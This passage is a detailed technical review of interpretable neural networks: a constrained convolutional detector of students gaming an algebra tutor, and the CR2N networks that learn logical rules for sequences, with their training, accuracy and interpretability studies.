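The matching layer replaces the prototype's fully connected layer. It has to give a clear yes or no, but gradient descent cannot train through a strict step function because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Pinto and Paquette therefore approximate the decision with smooth functions.

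The layer starts from each filter's highest score on the clip, f, and divides it by the sum of the filter's weights:

z = f / (Σ|w| + ε)

With binary weights, z is the fraction of requirements that the clip meets, and it equals 1 only when the clip meets all of them. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when a filter is empty. It also makes z equal 0 for an empty filter, which therefore never matches, even though every clip meets an empty list of requirements.

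Next, a steep sigmoid turns z into a value close to 0 or 1:

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−t(z − β)))

The offset β is the point at which a reaches 0.5, and Pinto and Paquette suggest a value near 0.99. The setting t controls the steepness. An example is a filter that requires 12 features, about the average in the finished detector, with t = 100 and β = 0.99.

| Requirements met | z | Sigmoid output a | Slope of the sigmoid |
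|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 1.000 | 0.73 | 19.7 |
| 11 of 12 | 0.917 | 0.0007 | 0.065 |
| 10 of 12 | 0.833 | 0.0000002 | 0.000016 |

A value of 0.5 or more counts as a match, so a clip that meets 11 of the 12 requirements gets almost no credit. A clip could miss one requirement and still reach 0.5 only if the filter had at least 100 requirements.

The layer then has to combine 2,048 outputs into one. Adding them up would be unsafe, because if every filter missed by a single requirement, 2,048 values of about 0.00065 would add up to 1.3, well above the threshold. The layer uses a softmax instead, which gives each filter a share of the final decision:

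sᵢ = e^(aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(aⱼ/τ)

The shares add up to 1, and larger outputs get larger shares. The network's output is the weighted average Σᵢ aᵢsᵢ. When the temperature τ is small, the best match gets a share close to 1, so the network's output is close to the largest aᵢ.

The temperature τ has to be small because there are so many filters. Suppose one filter matches with an output of 0.73 and the other 2,047 have outputs near 0. At τ = 0.1, the matching filter gets only 42% of the weight and the network's output is 0.31, so the network misses the match. At τ = 0.05, the matching filter gets 99.9% of the weight and the output is 0.73.

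The layer also depends on its weights being very close to binary. If the filter with 12 requirements had 20 other weights of 0.01, its weights would add up to 12.2. A clip that met all 12 requirements but had zeros under those 20 weights would get a z of 0.984 and a sigmoid output of 0.35. The filter would therefore fail to detect its own pattern, even though it would look correct in a picture.

### Why learning stalls

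After some time, the network stopped learning because the gradients had nearly vanished. The last column of the table shows one likely reason. Gradient descent multiplies the signal from the loss by the slope of each function between the loss and the weights. The slope of the sigmoid is t·a(1 − a), which is large near the threshold and tiny elsewhere. The slope is about 300 times smaller when a clip meets 11 of the 12 requirements than when it meets all 12, and more than a million times smaller when it meets 10.

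Suppose a gaming clip meets all but one of a filter's requirements. Lowering the unmet requirement's weight from 1 to 0 would make the clip match, but the sigmoid weakens the training signal for this change, and the binarising penalty holds the weight at 1.

When a clip matches a filter completely, it has every feature the filter requires. Changing the weight of any of those features changes the score and the sum of the weights equally, so z stays at 1. If the clip doesn't show gaming, the only way to reduce z is to raise the weight of a feature that the clip lacks, which adds a requirement to the filter. The binarising penalty works against this change, and the penalty on the number of features may too.

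The small slope is only part of the explanation, because the loss can partly offset it. For a gaming clip, the slope of −ln y is −1/y, which grows very large in magnitude as y approaches 0. If no filter matches the clip and nothing else contributes to the output, this steep slope can cancel most of the sigmoid's weakening effect. It can't once another filter matches the clip, or while another part of the network gives the clip a moderate score.

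Pinto and Paquette investigated the problem by switching off individual constraints and tracking the size of the gradients. They found that the stall came from the combination of the binarising penalty and the matching layer. They suggest that the sigmoid may become too steep too quickly, but think it more likely that several operations interact. A gentler sigmoid would make the outputs less clearly yes or no. At t = 20, the filter in the table would output 0.55 for a complete match and 0.19 for an 11-of-12 match.

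### A temporary branch for early training

A new filter with random weights rarely comes close to a complete match, so it would learn little from the matching layer alone. During training, Pinto and Paquette therefore add an ordinary fully connected layer alongside it, much like the one in the prototype. The network's output is a mixture of the two:

y = (1 − α)·y_ordinary + α·y_matching

At first α is 0, and only the ordinary branch affects the output. This branch responds to partial matches, so a filter that has learned some of the signs of gaming can improve gradually. As α rises, the output depends more on the matching layer. Once α passes a low threshold, Pinto and Paquette freeze the weights of the ordinary branch, so the network can then improve only by changing its filters.

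Training also uses dropout, which randomly leaves out some of the filters' scores at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. The finished detector uses neither dropout nor the ordinary branch.

### The order of the constraints

Each constraint has its own starting time and then increases gradually to full strength. Pinto and Paquette tried different starting times, growth rates and orders. They chose among them by accuracy on the validation clips and by whether the filters followed the constraints, using pictures of the filters saved during training. The best results came from introducing the constraints in this order:

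1. complete matching, by raising α
2. no impossible combinations
3. one submission type per step
4. few features per step
5. binary weights

When matching was introduced too late, the network often failed to learn patterns that matched the clips exactly. The ordinary branch is a plausible cause. There, each sign of gaming adds to the score, so a filter can be useful even if it combines signs that rarely occur together. If the matching layer is added after a filter has learned such a mixture, hardly any clip matches the filter completely, and the sigmoid provides little signal for changing it.

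The binarising penalty is switched on last so that the other penalties can move the weights first. Suppose one of a step's five help-related weights is 1 and the other four are 0, while its attempt-related weights have a higher average. The penalty on impossible combinations is then 0.2² = 0.04, and it pushes the weight of 1 downwards with a slope of 2 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.08. The binarising penalty resists with a slope of 1, so the impossible combination stays unless its penalty's coefficient, γ₄, is more than 12.5 times the binarising coefficient, γ₁. While the binarising penalty is off, even a small push can remove the combination.

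This order gives the weights time to take a sensible form before they become hard to change. It also makes the result depend on many choices outside the template, because the four penalties and the matching layer each need a starting time and a growth rate, and several have further settings.

### Fifty eras of training

Even the best schedule did not prevent the stall, so Pinto and Paquette restarted part of the training at regular intervals, which they call eras. The network trained for 50 eras of 200 epochs each, or 10,000 passes through the training clips.

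At the end of each era, they gave new random weights to every filter that was empty or had a precision below 0.3. This cutoff is about five times the share of gaming among all clips, so it removes filters that do little better than chance but keeps some that are wrong more often than right. They also reset the coefficients of the four penalties to zero and repeated the gradual increases. With the binarising penalty temporarily removed, the surviving filters could change again, and the new ones could learn other patterns.

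They did not reset α, so new filters in later eras start with the matching layer already active, whereas it was introduced gradually for the original filters. With the illustrative settings used above, a filter with z = 0.5 has a sigmoid slope of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, so it gets practically no signal through the matching layer unless the loss compensates. The ordinary branch can still help if α stops short of 1, but its frozen weights belong to the first era's filters, so a new filter may inherit a weight that suited a completely different pattern.

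Pinto and Paquette regard the eras as a workaround for the stall and would prefer to fix its cause. The restarts were still useful, because the researchers saved all 2,048 filters at the end of each era. This gave them 102,400 in total, including many that survived from one era to the next. They could then discard duplicates and combine the most useful filters from any era into a single detector.

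This is possible because the matching layer uses the same rule to calculate its weights from each filter. A filter therefore matches the same clips when it is moved from one stage of training to another, and adding it to the detector can only add to the clips that the detector flags. In an ordinary network, a moved filter would also need the later weights that had adapted to it.

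## The gaming detector: accuracy, learned patterns and tests with people

Pinto and Paquette saved 102,400 filters over fifty eras of training, but most were repeats or detected gaming poorly. They kept 132, loaded them into the matching layer, and tested the resulting model on clips not used in training.

### From 102,400 filters to 132

They first kept the 25,981 filters with a precision above 0.3. After they removed exact duplicates, 1,359 remained.

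Many of those filters were redundant. Suppose filter A requires a request for help followed by an incorrect attempt, and filter B requires both of these and a similar answer at the third action. Every clip that matches B also matches A. The detector flags a clip if any filter matches, so removing B doesn't change any decisions. Pinto and Paquette kept only the more general filter in such cases, which left 210 filters.

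They then ranked the 210 filters by precision on the training clips. Precision ranged from 0.302 to 1.0, with a mean of 0.610. They calculated the validation kappa for the best filter, the best two, the best three and so on, and kept the best 132.

Stopping early makes sense because false alarms accumulate as filters are added. If two filters match the same six gaming clips, and each also matches four non-gaming clips that the other doesn't, each has a precision of 0.6. Together they flag 14 clips, of which six are gaming, so their combined precision is 0.43. The individual precisions of the best 132 filters must average more than 0.610, but the detector they form had a precision of 0.499 on the same training clips.

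The order of the steps may have excluded some good patterns from the detector. Suppose filter A is right only 35% of the time and filter B is right 90% of the time. The redundancy check removes B because A covers it. If A then ranks below the cutoff, the detector has neither. Ranking the filters by precision before removing the redundant ones would have kept B.

Pinto and Paquette were surprised that so many restarts produced so few distinct filters. They suggest the constraints were too restrictive, so training kept arriving at the same solutions. The duplicates are weak evidence for this, because a filter that formed in the first era and survived every reset would appear 50 times. Survival alone could explain why the 25,981 saved filters contain an average of 19 copies of each distinct one.

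### Results on the test clips

The published rates imply that 135 of the 2,170 test clips show gaming and that the detector flagged 176 clips, 57 of them correctly. It raised 119 false alarms and missed 78 gaming clips. Its accuracy is 90.9%, below the 93.8% that a program would reach by never flagging a clip.

| Detector | Kappa, test | Precision, test | Recall, test | AUC, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
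| Constrained network, 132 filters | 0.319 | 0.324 | 0.422 | 0.847 |
| The expert's 13 patterns | 0.330 | 0.307 | 0.528 | not applicable |
| Older machine-learned model | 0.218 | not given | not given | 0.691 |
| Naive Bayes ensemble | 0.376 | not given | not given | 0.876 |

Baker and de Carvalho built the older model in 2008 from the same labels. The ensemble comes from a 2019 comparison by Paquette and Baker. It combines naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from each feature as though the features were independent. A program assembled the ensemble's features from the expert's building blocks.

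Pinto and Paquette call their network's performance comparable to that of the expert's patterns. The test included only 135 gaming clips, too few to show which is better. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the network's kappa runs from 0.25 to 0.39, and it would be wider if it accounted for the similarity between clips from the same student. The interval contains the kappas of the expert's patterns and the ensemble, but not that of the older model. A clip-by-clip comparison of the detectors could pick up smaller differences, but Pinto and Paquette don't report one.

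All four detectors agree with the expert much less than trained coders agree with one another. *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models* (Paquette, Baker and colleagues, 2015) reports that the expert who labelled the clips had previously reached a kappa above 0.6 with another expert. In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* (Levin, Baker and colleagues), two people who coded newer clips from the same line of tutors reached a kappa of 0.62.

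When the network flags a clip as gaming, it is right slightly more often than the expert's patterns are, but it finds 42% of the gaming clips, compared with 53% for the patterns. Pinto and Paquette attribute this to the learned filters having more requirements, which makes them match fewer clips, whether or not the clips show gaming.

The network's AUC of 0.847, which looks much better than its kappa, doesn't measure how well the rule that people are supposed to read performs. For a detector that answers only yes or no, AUC is (1 + recall − false-alarm rate) / 2. The network raised false alarms on 119 of the 2,035 clips without gaming, so its yes-or-no answers have an AUC of only 0.68. The same formula gives the expert's patterns about 0.72. The rest of the network's 0.847 must come from its graded output, which is slightly higher for a clip that misses one requirement than for one that misses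 three. Someone who used the network to rank students by suspicion would be relying on these near misses, which don't count under the stated rule.

Paquette and colleagues found a similar trade-off between two of their naive Bayes models. The one that relied mainly on patterns had a kappa of 0.477 and an AUC of 0.770 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The one that used only counts of actions had a lower kappa (0.332) but a higher AUC (0.875). The researchers explain that patterns capture the order of actions, while counts provide a finer scale for ranking clips.

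### The fastest clips are missing

Pinto and Paquette kept only five-action clips, which removed the fastest student behaviour. Paquette and colleagues explain that a clip had to last at least 20 seconds. If five actions took less time, the researchers added five more at a time until the clip was long enough. A student who entered five guesses in ten seconds would therefore be in an excluded clip of at least ten actions.

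Gaming is more common in the clips that Pinto and Paquette excluded. The full dataset has 708 gaming clips, and the published rates imply that about 527 of them are among the 8,732 clips they kept. So about 11% of the 1,665 excluded clips show gaming, compared with 6% of those they kept. The filters can slide along a longer clip without any change to the network, so they could have tested the finished detector on the excluded clips too.

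The restriction also affects the comparison with the expert's patterns. The 2014 study tested the patterns on a quarter of the clips, or about 2,599, and the network's 2,170 test clips are the five-action clips from that set. Pinto and Paquette describe the two test sets as the same, but the kappa of 0.330 they quote is the 2014 figure for the larger set. The patterns' precision and recall also fit the larger set better, since they give a kappa of 0.331 if 6.8% of clips show gaming, as in the full dataset, and 0.336 if 6.2% do, as in the network's test set. This difference is small, but the two detectors' kappas differ by only 0.011. Running the 13 patterns on the 2,170 clips would give a direct comparison.

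### No unconstrained baseline

None of these comparisons measures how much the template reduces accuracy. That would require a network with the same filters and training clips but without the penalties and the matching layer, which the 2025 paper doesn't include. The ablation study that Pinto and Paquette planned would also show which constraints, if any, reduce accuracy. The expert's patterns can't serve as the baseline because a person chose every entry, which is an even stricter constraint.

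The naive Bayes ensemble is the closest comparison to the network. It also uses the expert's features, but it can give each pattern its own weight and add up partial evidence. Its kappa is 0.057 higher than the network's. The network's all-or-nothing rule may explain some of that gap, but the ensemble also uses action counts and a different learning method, so the gap isn't an estimate of how much accuracy the rule loses.

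Levin and colleagues provide a less direct comparison. They trained several standard models on 18,737 labelled clips from the same tutor and school year, but from three schools. Each clip was described by 153 summary statistics, such as the average time per action and the number of recent errors. A random forest reached an AUC of 0.784, a boosted-tree program called XGBoost 0.763, and a single decision tree 0.736. These models had no restrictions on their form, yet all three scored below the constrained network's 0.847.

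This doesn't mean that the template improves accuracy. Levin and colleagues put all of each student's clips in either the training data or the test data, which is a harder test if the network's split mixed them. The higher figure also depends on the network's near misses. Good features plausibly matter more for this task than how flexible the model is, since the network and the ensemble both use features from the expert's interviews and both have a higher AUC than the models that use general statistics.

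### Did the network overfit?

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Pinto and Paquette argue that their network did not overfit, because it predicted gaming on new clips about as well as the expert's patterns did. But the network performed much worse in testing than in training.

| Clips | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.541 | 0.499 | 0.672 |
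| Validation | 0.380 | 0.360 | 0.513 |
| Test | 0.319 | 0.324 | 0.422 |

Overfitting may not explain all of the network's 0.22 drop in kappa. The kappa of the expert's patterns also fell, from 0.430 on the clips used to develop them to 0.330 on the test clips. The test clips may be harder, or the researchers may have fitted the patterns a little too closely to the cases they discussed with the expert. Even if harder clips caused that whole drop of 0.10, they would explain less than half of the network's drop. Overfitting is the most likely cause of the rest.

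The way Pinto and Paquette selected the filters makes this more likely. About 6% of training clips show gaming, so a filter that matched three random clips would include at least one gaming clip 17% of the time. Its precision would then be at least 0.33, enough to pass the first cut. They don't report how many clips each filter matches, but all 132 filters together match only about 211 gaming clips in the training data. Unless the filters overlap heavily, many of them depend on one or two examples.

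Pinto and Paquette's evidence indicates that the detector learned something that carries over to new clips, but the table indicates that it also learned a good deal that doesn't.

Another tutoring program would be a harder test, which the expert's patterns have already passed. Paquette and colleagues applied them unchanged to a scatterplot lesson in a related tutor for younger students. The patterns reached a kappa of 0.459 to 0.483, depending on whose labels the researchers used. The pattern-based naive Bayes model, which had done better than the expert's patterns on data from the original tutor, scored 0.438 to 0.451. On ASSISTments, a tutor with a different structure, the patterns' kappa dropped to 0.228 to 0.256, but they still generally did better than the machine-learned models.

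Simplicity also helped in the study by Levin and colleagues, where a decision tree trained on data from 2005 maintained its performance on data from 2021, while newer methods performed less well. Pinto and Paquette tested their network only on Cognitive Tutor Algebra. Its template resembles the expert's patterns, which transferred well. But its filters are much more specific than those patterns, and a filter that requires something peculiar to one tutor could fail to match in another.

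### Patterns the expert did not write

The network didn't reproduce any of the expert's patterns. To compare the two sets, Pinto and Paquette converted the expert's patterns to the filters' format. Two of the 13 patterns had a flexible similar-answer condition, so they wrote each of those as two grids, which brought the total to 15. They added a blank action to the beginning or end of two-action patterns and cut four-action patterns to their first or last three actions. They acknowledge that the expert might no longer regard a shortened pattern as a sign of gaming.

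They measured similarity by edit distance, the number of entries that must be switched between 0 and 1 to turn one grid into another. The average distance between a learned filter and an expert pattern was 13.5. Only three pairs were close, with distances of 3 or 5.

Much of the distance comes from the filters' size. Learned filters have 12.0 requirements on average, ranging from 4 to 18, while the expert's three-action patterns have 4.9, ranging from 4 to 7. If two grids have a and b requirements and share c of them, their edit distance is

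d = a + b − 2c.

With the average values, 13.5 = 12.0 + 4.9 − 2c, so c is about 1.7. A typical learned filter therefore shares fewer than two requirements with a typical expert pattern and has about ten that the pattern lacks. Two learned filters are 12.9 apart on average, so they share between five and six of their 12 requirements, more than a learned filter typically shares with an expert pattern.

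The average is still a poor measure of whether the network learned patterns like the expert's. Two expert patterns with five requirements each and nothing in common would be 10 apart, so even a perfect copy of the expert's set would have a large average distance from the original patterns. The lack of exact matches and the small number of close pairs are better evidence.

Edit distance also doesn't measure whether two patterns flag the same clips. A filter could contain an entire expert pattern plus seven requirements that nearly every clip meets. It would be 7 edits away from that pattern but would flag almost the same clips. Comparing the flagged clips would show how often this happens and whether the two detectors catch different cases of gaming, in which case combining them could raise recall. Pinto and Paquette don't report how many of the network's 57 correct flags the expert's patterns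 also caught.

### Why the filters are so dense

Pinto and Paquette had added a penalty to prevent filters this dense. They see the average of 12 requirements as another sign that the constraints as a whole were too restrictive and trapped the network in poor solutions.

Another likely cause is the reliance on precision. Adding a requirement to a filter can only reduce the number of clips it matches, and precision rises if the requirement removes more ordinary clips than gaming clips. Pinto and Paquette used precision to decide which filters to reset, which to keep and how to rank them, and none of these steps penalised a filter for finding very little gaming. The redundancy check was the only step that favoured general filters, and it could do so only when the network had learned both a general filter and a more specific version.

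Some of the 12 requirements may be unnecessary. If every clip that meets the other 11 also meets the twelfth, deleting the twelfth makes the filter easier to read without changing any decision on the available data. Pinto and Paquette removed redundant filters but don't describe removing redundant requirements within a filter.

### Reading 132 patterns

The detector contains about 1,580 requirements (132 × 12.0), while the expert's 13 patterns contain about 66.

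If the detector flags a clip, the reader needs only the filter that matched. Pinto and Paquette show how to present a filter as a grid, a bulleted list or a few sentences, which a language model could write. In their example, the student asks for help while searching for the bottom-out hint, makes a wrong guess, and then returns to the same place without reading the error message. A teacher could check this description against the log. A typical filter has more features than the seven or eight listed in the example, so its description would be noticeably longer.

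Turning a filter into prose can also change its meaning, even though the weights are faithful. The list in the example has a feature called "RepeatedStep", while in the corresponding sentence the student repeats "their previous attempt". Trying the same step again is different from entering the same answer again, and a reader would need the feature's definition to know which one the detector checks.

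Explaining why the detector did not flag a clip takes much more work. The reader has to confirm that none of the 132 filters matches at any of its five positions along the clip, which makes 660 comparisons. Many fail at the first requirement, and a computer can do all of them instantly, but the complete explanation is a list of 132 failures. Describing only the filter that came closest to matching is shorter, but it leaves out the other 131.

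Understanding the detector as a whole is even harder. Pinto and Paquette suggest summarising it by its most common patterns or most important features. People could understand such a summary, but it would not account for every prediction. The filters' explanatory potential of 100% applies only to the full set, which few people would read.

### Asking people to act as the detector

Pinto and Paquette chose two tasks from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's framework for evaluating interpretability to find out what people can do with the filters. In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and the explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and has to find a change to the input that would alter that output.

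In 2024, Pinto and Paquette described a questionnaire that applies both tasks to the gaming detector. It shows a clip as a grid of 24 features by five actions, with blue cells for features that are present. Several of the network's filters appear beside the clip as green grids, each three actions wide. For forward simulation, participants decide whether the model would label the clip as gaming and, if so, which pattern matches. For counterfactual simulation, they choose one change from a list that includes options such as "add v07 to action 2". They also rate their confidence in each answer.

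Suppose a filter requires a search for the bottom-out hint, then an incorrect attempt, then a similar incorrect attempt. A clip meets all of these requirements except that its last answer isn't similar to the one before. If no other filter matches, the correct prediction is "not gaming", and marking the last answer as similar would change it to "gaming". Changing a prediction from "gaming" to "not gaming" is harder when several filters match the same clip, because removing one feature reverses the prediction only if it breaks every match.

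People can succeed at the test only if the explanation is faithful and understandable. Asking them for the matching pattern helps expose lucky guesses, since random guessing would get half of the gaming-or-not answers right.

Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that participants could succeed just by comparing coloured squares, because the questionnaire labels the features v01 to v24 instead of naming them. A nonsensical filter would therefore be just as easy to apply as a sensible one. They also acknowledge that the test measures intelligibility only at a surface level and can't assess whether an explanation is plausible.

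In their research proposal, Pinto and colleagues planned to pilot the questionnaire with graduate students and then recruit about 100 people through two learning-analytics societies. Each participant would do each task five times. At that sample size, they expected to estimate the accuracy rate to within 10 percentage points. They also planned to compare people with and without machine-learning experience, and to vary the number of filters shown to see whether errors increased with complexity.

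Varying the number of filters is especially important because the detector has 132 of them. A participant who does well with five filters shows that individual filters are readable, but this is little evidence that people can understand the whole set. The proposal has no comparison group working with ordinary real-valued filters or post-hoc explanations, so good results would show that people can use the constrained filters, but not how much the constraint helped.

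Pinto's December 2025 dissertation reports that education researchers, regardless of their experience with machine learning, could use the explanations to predict the model's outputs accurately and to identify how to change those outputs. Pinto considers this strong evidence that the explanations are faithful and intelligible. The dissertation's abstract does not give the number of participants, their accuracy or the number of filters they saw. These figures matter especially for the comparison by experience, because a small study could easily miss a real difference between the groups.

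The result fits the detector's design, because comparing two 0/1 grids requires patience more than expertise. But the participants were researchers, so the study provides no direct evidence about teachers or students, who would have less time and different questions.

### An expert's judgement of the learned patterns

Because the questionnaire couldn't test whether the patterns made sense, the proposal included an interview with an expert on gaming. The expert would look at each learned pattern, think aloud, and explain why it did or didn't indicate gaming. Pinto and colleagues thought that patterns unlike the expert's original 13 might reflect behaviour that people had overlooked, or might be nonsense.

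According to the dissertation, the expert confirmed that most of the learned patterns were valid indicators of gaming, though the earlier set of expert patterns did not include them. Pinto concludes that interpretable models could help researchers discover new knowledge as well as make predictions. The finding also makes the large edit distances less worrying, since a pattern can differ greatly from those in the original set and still describe gaming.

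However, it comes from one expert, and people are good at finding reasons for a pattern once they know that a model selected it. The interview plan doesn't include random patterns that satisfy the same constraints, a control that would have shown how readily the expert accepts a plausible-looking grid.

The expert approved most of the learned patterns, yet 119 of the detector's 176 flags in the test disagreed with the labels. The patterns that the expert rejected may have caused many of these errors. But the expert's own 13 patterns have a precision of only 0.307, so even a pattern that an expert considers valid can be wrong more often than right. Such a pattern may describe behaviour that is generally suspicious, even when the full record of a particular clip, with its timings and the student's typed answers, suggests an honest mistake.

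A readable filter could help a teacher notice such a mistake by showing exactly which actions led to the flag. Neither simulation task tests this, because participants succeed by predicting what the detector will do, even when it is wrong.

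## Convolutional networks that learn exact logical rules for sequences

The gaming detector applies a logical rule only approximately, because the rule holds only if training leaves the weights very close to 0 or 1. *Neural-based classification rule learning for sequential data* (Collery, Bonnard and colleagues, 2023) describes the Convolutional Rule Neural Network (CR2N), which uses the same kind of rule, an "or" of "and" conditions, but has weights that are all exactly 0 or 1 once training ends. The researchers also tested CR2N on artificial sequences they had labelled with their own rules, which makes it possible to check whether the network found the right rule as well as the right answers.

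### The rules the network can express

CR2N reads a sequence of symbols, such as letters, through a sliding window of fixed length. It has four layers, and the 0/1 weights in each layer select what goes into the rule:

1. An "or" layer lists the letters that each place in the window accepts.
2. An "and" layer combines places into conditions that must all hold.
3. A second "or" layer joins these combinations.
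4. A last "or" layer selects the positions along the sequence where a match counts.

For inputs xᵢ and weights wᵢ that are all 0 or 1, the two operations are

OR: min(Σ wᵢxᵢ, 1)

AND: 1 − min(Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ), 1)

The "and" formula counts the selected inputs that are missing and gives 1 only if there are none.

All the combinations share one list of accepted letters for each place, so a window of two can't express "A then B, or B then A". Both places would have to accept both letters, which would also match "A then A". A window of three can express it by accepting A, B and A in that order, and combining the first two places or the last two. The network has no "not" operation, so with an alphabet of A to F, "not A" has to be written as five conditions, "B or C or D or E or F". *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) adds "not" to networks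 of this type.

Collery and colleagues distinguish local from global patterns. A local pattern has a fixed position, counted back from the last letter, t. For example, "C at t−4" means that the fifth letter from the end is C. A global pattern can occur anywhere in the sequence. The last layer could in principle learn either kind, but they train a separate model for each. In the global model, they fix all the last layer's weights at 1.

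### Reading a filter by hand

One example has a window of three positions that accepts B in the first, D in the second and C in the third. The "and" layer makes two combinations, B with D and D with C, and the next layer keeps both. The table shows this filter applied to the sequence A B D A C B D, with two blanks added at each end.

| Window | B first? | D second? | C third? | B and D | D and C | Output |
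|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – – A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| – A B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A B D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B D A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D A C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A C B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C B D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B D – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D – – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the global model, the filter means "B followed by D, or D followed by C, anywhere in the sequence". If the last layer of a local model keeps only the position of the window B D A, the rule becomes "(B at t−5 and D at t−4) or (D at t−4 and C at t−3)". Both rules hold for this sequence. Adding another A to the end moves every earlier letter one step further from the end, so the local rule becomes false while the global rule stays true.

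### Exact weights and short rules

During training, gradient descent adjusts an unrestricted number for each weight, and a sigmoid converts that number into the weight, which can vary smoothly between 0 and 1. For testing and for printing the rule, the program sets every weight of 0.5 or more to 1 and the rest to 0.

The method comes from an earlier one for tables of numbers, which Kusters, Kim and colleagues (2022) described in *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features*. They used weights w = σ(u/τ) and lowered the temperature τ during training, which made the sigmoid steeper. At τ = 0.0001, the network and its printed rule gave almost the same outputs. CR2N instead adds random noise inside the sigmoid, stretches the result to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and clips it to between 0 and 1. A sigmoid output below about 0.083 becomes exactly 0 and one above about 0.917 becomes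 exactly 1, so some weights are already binary during training.

Gradients can still vanish, because the "and" formula is flat once the weights of the missing inputs add up to more than 1. A combination learns nothing from an example where this happens. The gaming detector's matching layer stalled for a similar reason.

To keep rules short, Collery and colleagues add a penalty of 0.00001 to the loss for each condition in the rule. With 600 training sequences, one more error raises the mean squared error by about 0.0017, which equals the penalty for about 167 conditions, so the penalty mostly matters when rules are equally accurate.

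Pruning does more. Every 16 training steps, the program switches off the weights whose underlying numbers fall below a given fraction of the largest one. At step s of s_f, the fraction is

r = 0.99 · [1 − (1 − s/s_f)³]

The pruning threshold reaches 27% of the largest weight after a tenth of the training and 87% at the halfway point. By the end, pruning keeps only weights within 1% of the largest. On balanced data for the rule "C at t−4", the local model with a window of six classified every test sequence correctly with or without pruning. Its rules had an average of 12.6 conditions without pruning and exactly one with it.

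### How often it found the true rule

The artificial data consist of eight sets of 1,000 sequences, each 4 to 14 letters long and using the letters A to F. Each of four rules labels two sets, a balanced one with equal numbers of positive and negative sequences and an unbalanced one. The researchers trained every version of the network ten times from different starting weights. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which is 50% for a network that always gives the same answer.

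They don't report how often the network recovered the true rule, but in many cases the count can be worked out from their averages and standard deviations. For "C at t−4" on unbalanced data, one version averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy (standard deviation 15.0) and 0.9 conditions per rule (standard deviation 0.3). Nine perfect one-condition rules and one empty rule give exactly these figures. The table shows the counts for a window of six and pruning that starts after 30 epochs.

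| True rule | Model | Recovered, balanced data | Positives in unbalanced data | Recovered, unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C at t−4 | Local | 10 of 10 | 14.2% | 9 of 10 |
| A at t−6 and C at t−4 | Local | 9 of 10 | 1.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Either A at t−6 with C at t−4, or B at t−5 with C at t−3 | Local | 0 of 10 | 3.6% | 0 of 10 |
| B followed by D, anywhere | Global | 9 of 10 | 20.4% | 10 of 10 |

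The total is 47 of 80 runs. Where the balanced count is 9, the tenth run also classified every test sequence correctly, but with a longer rule. The network can learn the third rule, since Collery and colleagues print a perfect copy from a run with pruning from the start. With later pruning, no run can have been perfect, because the average accuracy was 96.8% with a standard deviation of 0.9.

Across both models, both window lengths and all three pruning schedules, all 240 runs on the two rarest classes ended with an empty rule, which never fires. With 1.5% positives, the training data contain about nine positive sequences, and an empty rule is already 98.5% accurate. The program keeps the version of the network with the highest validation accuracy, so it keeps the empty rule, usually from about the first epoch. After a reviewer's comment, the researchers added an experiment to their code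 repository that removes some examples from the larger class.

The results in the table also depend on choosing the right kind of model. On the balanced data for "B followed by D", an unpruned local model with a window of six was right every time, but its rules averaged 122.6 conditions because it spelled out the pattern position by position. The wrong kind of model can also produce a rule that is easy to misread. On the third rule, a global model learned "A or B, any letter, C, any two letters, then A, B, C, D, E or F". The last condition rejects the blanks at the end of the sequence, so the rule requires at least three letters after the C, but a reader could think the condition has no effect because it accepts every letter in the alphabet. A global rule can't come any closer to the fixed positions in the true rule.

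An earlier short paper, *Learning binary classification rules for sequential data* (Collery and Kusters, 2022), used a simpler version on 10,000 artificial sequences and reached 100% accuracy in 8 of 10 training runs. The window length was already the main limitation, because the network can't find a pattern longer than its window.

### Peptides

The real data are 949 peptides, written as strings of 5 to 38 letters, one for each amino acid. The network has to separate the 750 that the dataset labels "inactive-virtual" from the other 199, which laboratories had tested against breast cancer cells. Always choosing the larger class gives an accuracy of 79%.

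| Model, window and pruning | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 6, none | 92.1% | 83.5% | about 3,900 |
| Local, 6, after 30 epochs | 91.7% | 83.5% | about 1,800 |
| Global, 6, after 30 epochs | 91.0% | 82.0% | 97 |
| Global, 3, from the start | 85.3% | 67.3% | 19 |

The most accurate model's rule has 3,900 conditions, which is too long for anyone to read. The global model is about one point less accurate, but its rule is one fortieth as long. One of the printed rules accepts any of nine amino acids, then any three amino acids, then any of ten. This rule is easy to understand, but a biologist would have to judge whether the lists of nine and ten amino acids have any biological meaning.

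Collery and colleagues did not train an unconstrained network. They consider CR2N's accuracy comparable to the roughly 92% that Nwegbu, Tirunagari and Windridge reported in *A novel kernel based approach to arbitrary length symbolic data* (2022), using a measure of how many edits turn one sequence into another. But Nwegbu and colleagues used equal numbers from the two classes, so their 92.9% should be compared with CR2N's balanced accuracy of 83.5%, which is about nine points lower. Their best combination of measures reached 96.8%. They also tested an LSTM, an unconstrained neural network, which reached only 85.1% but was at a disadvantage because its input recorded which amino acids a peptide contained and left out their order. The two papers also split the data differently, so these gaps are rough.

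### Rounding or a penalty

If researchers test the network after rounding its weights, as Collery and colleagues did, the printed rule is guaranteed to match the tested model exactly. A penalty like |w² − w| doesn't guarantee this, because it can leave weights that aren't exactly 0 or 1.

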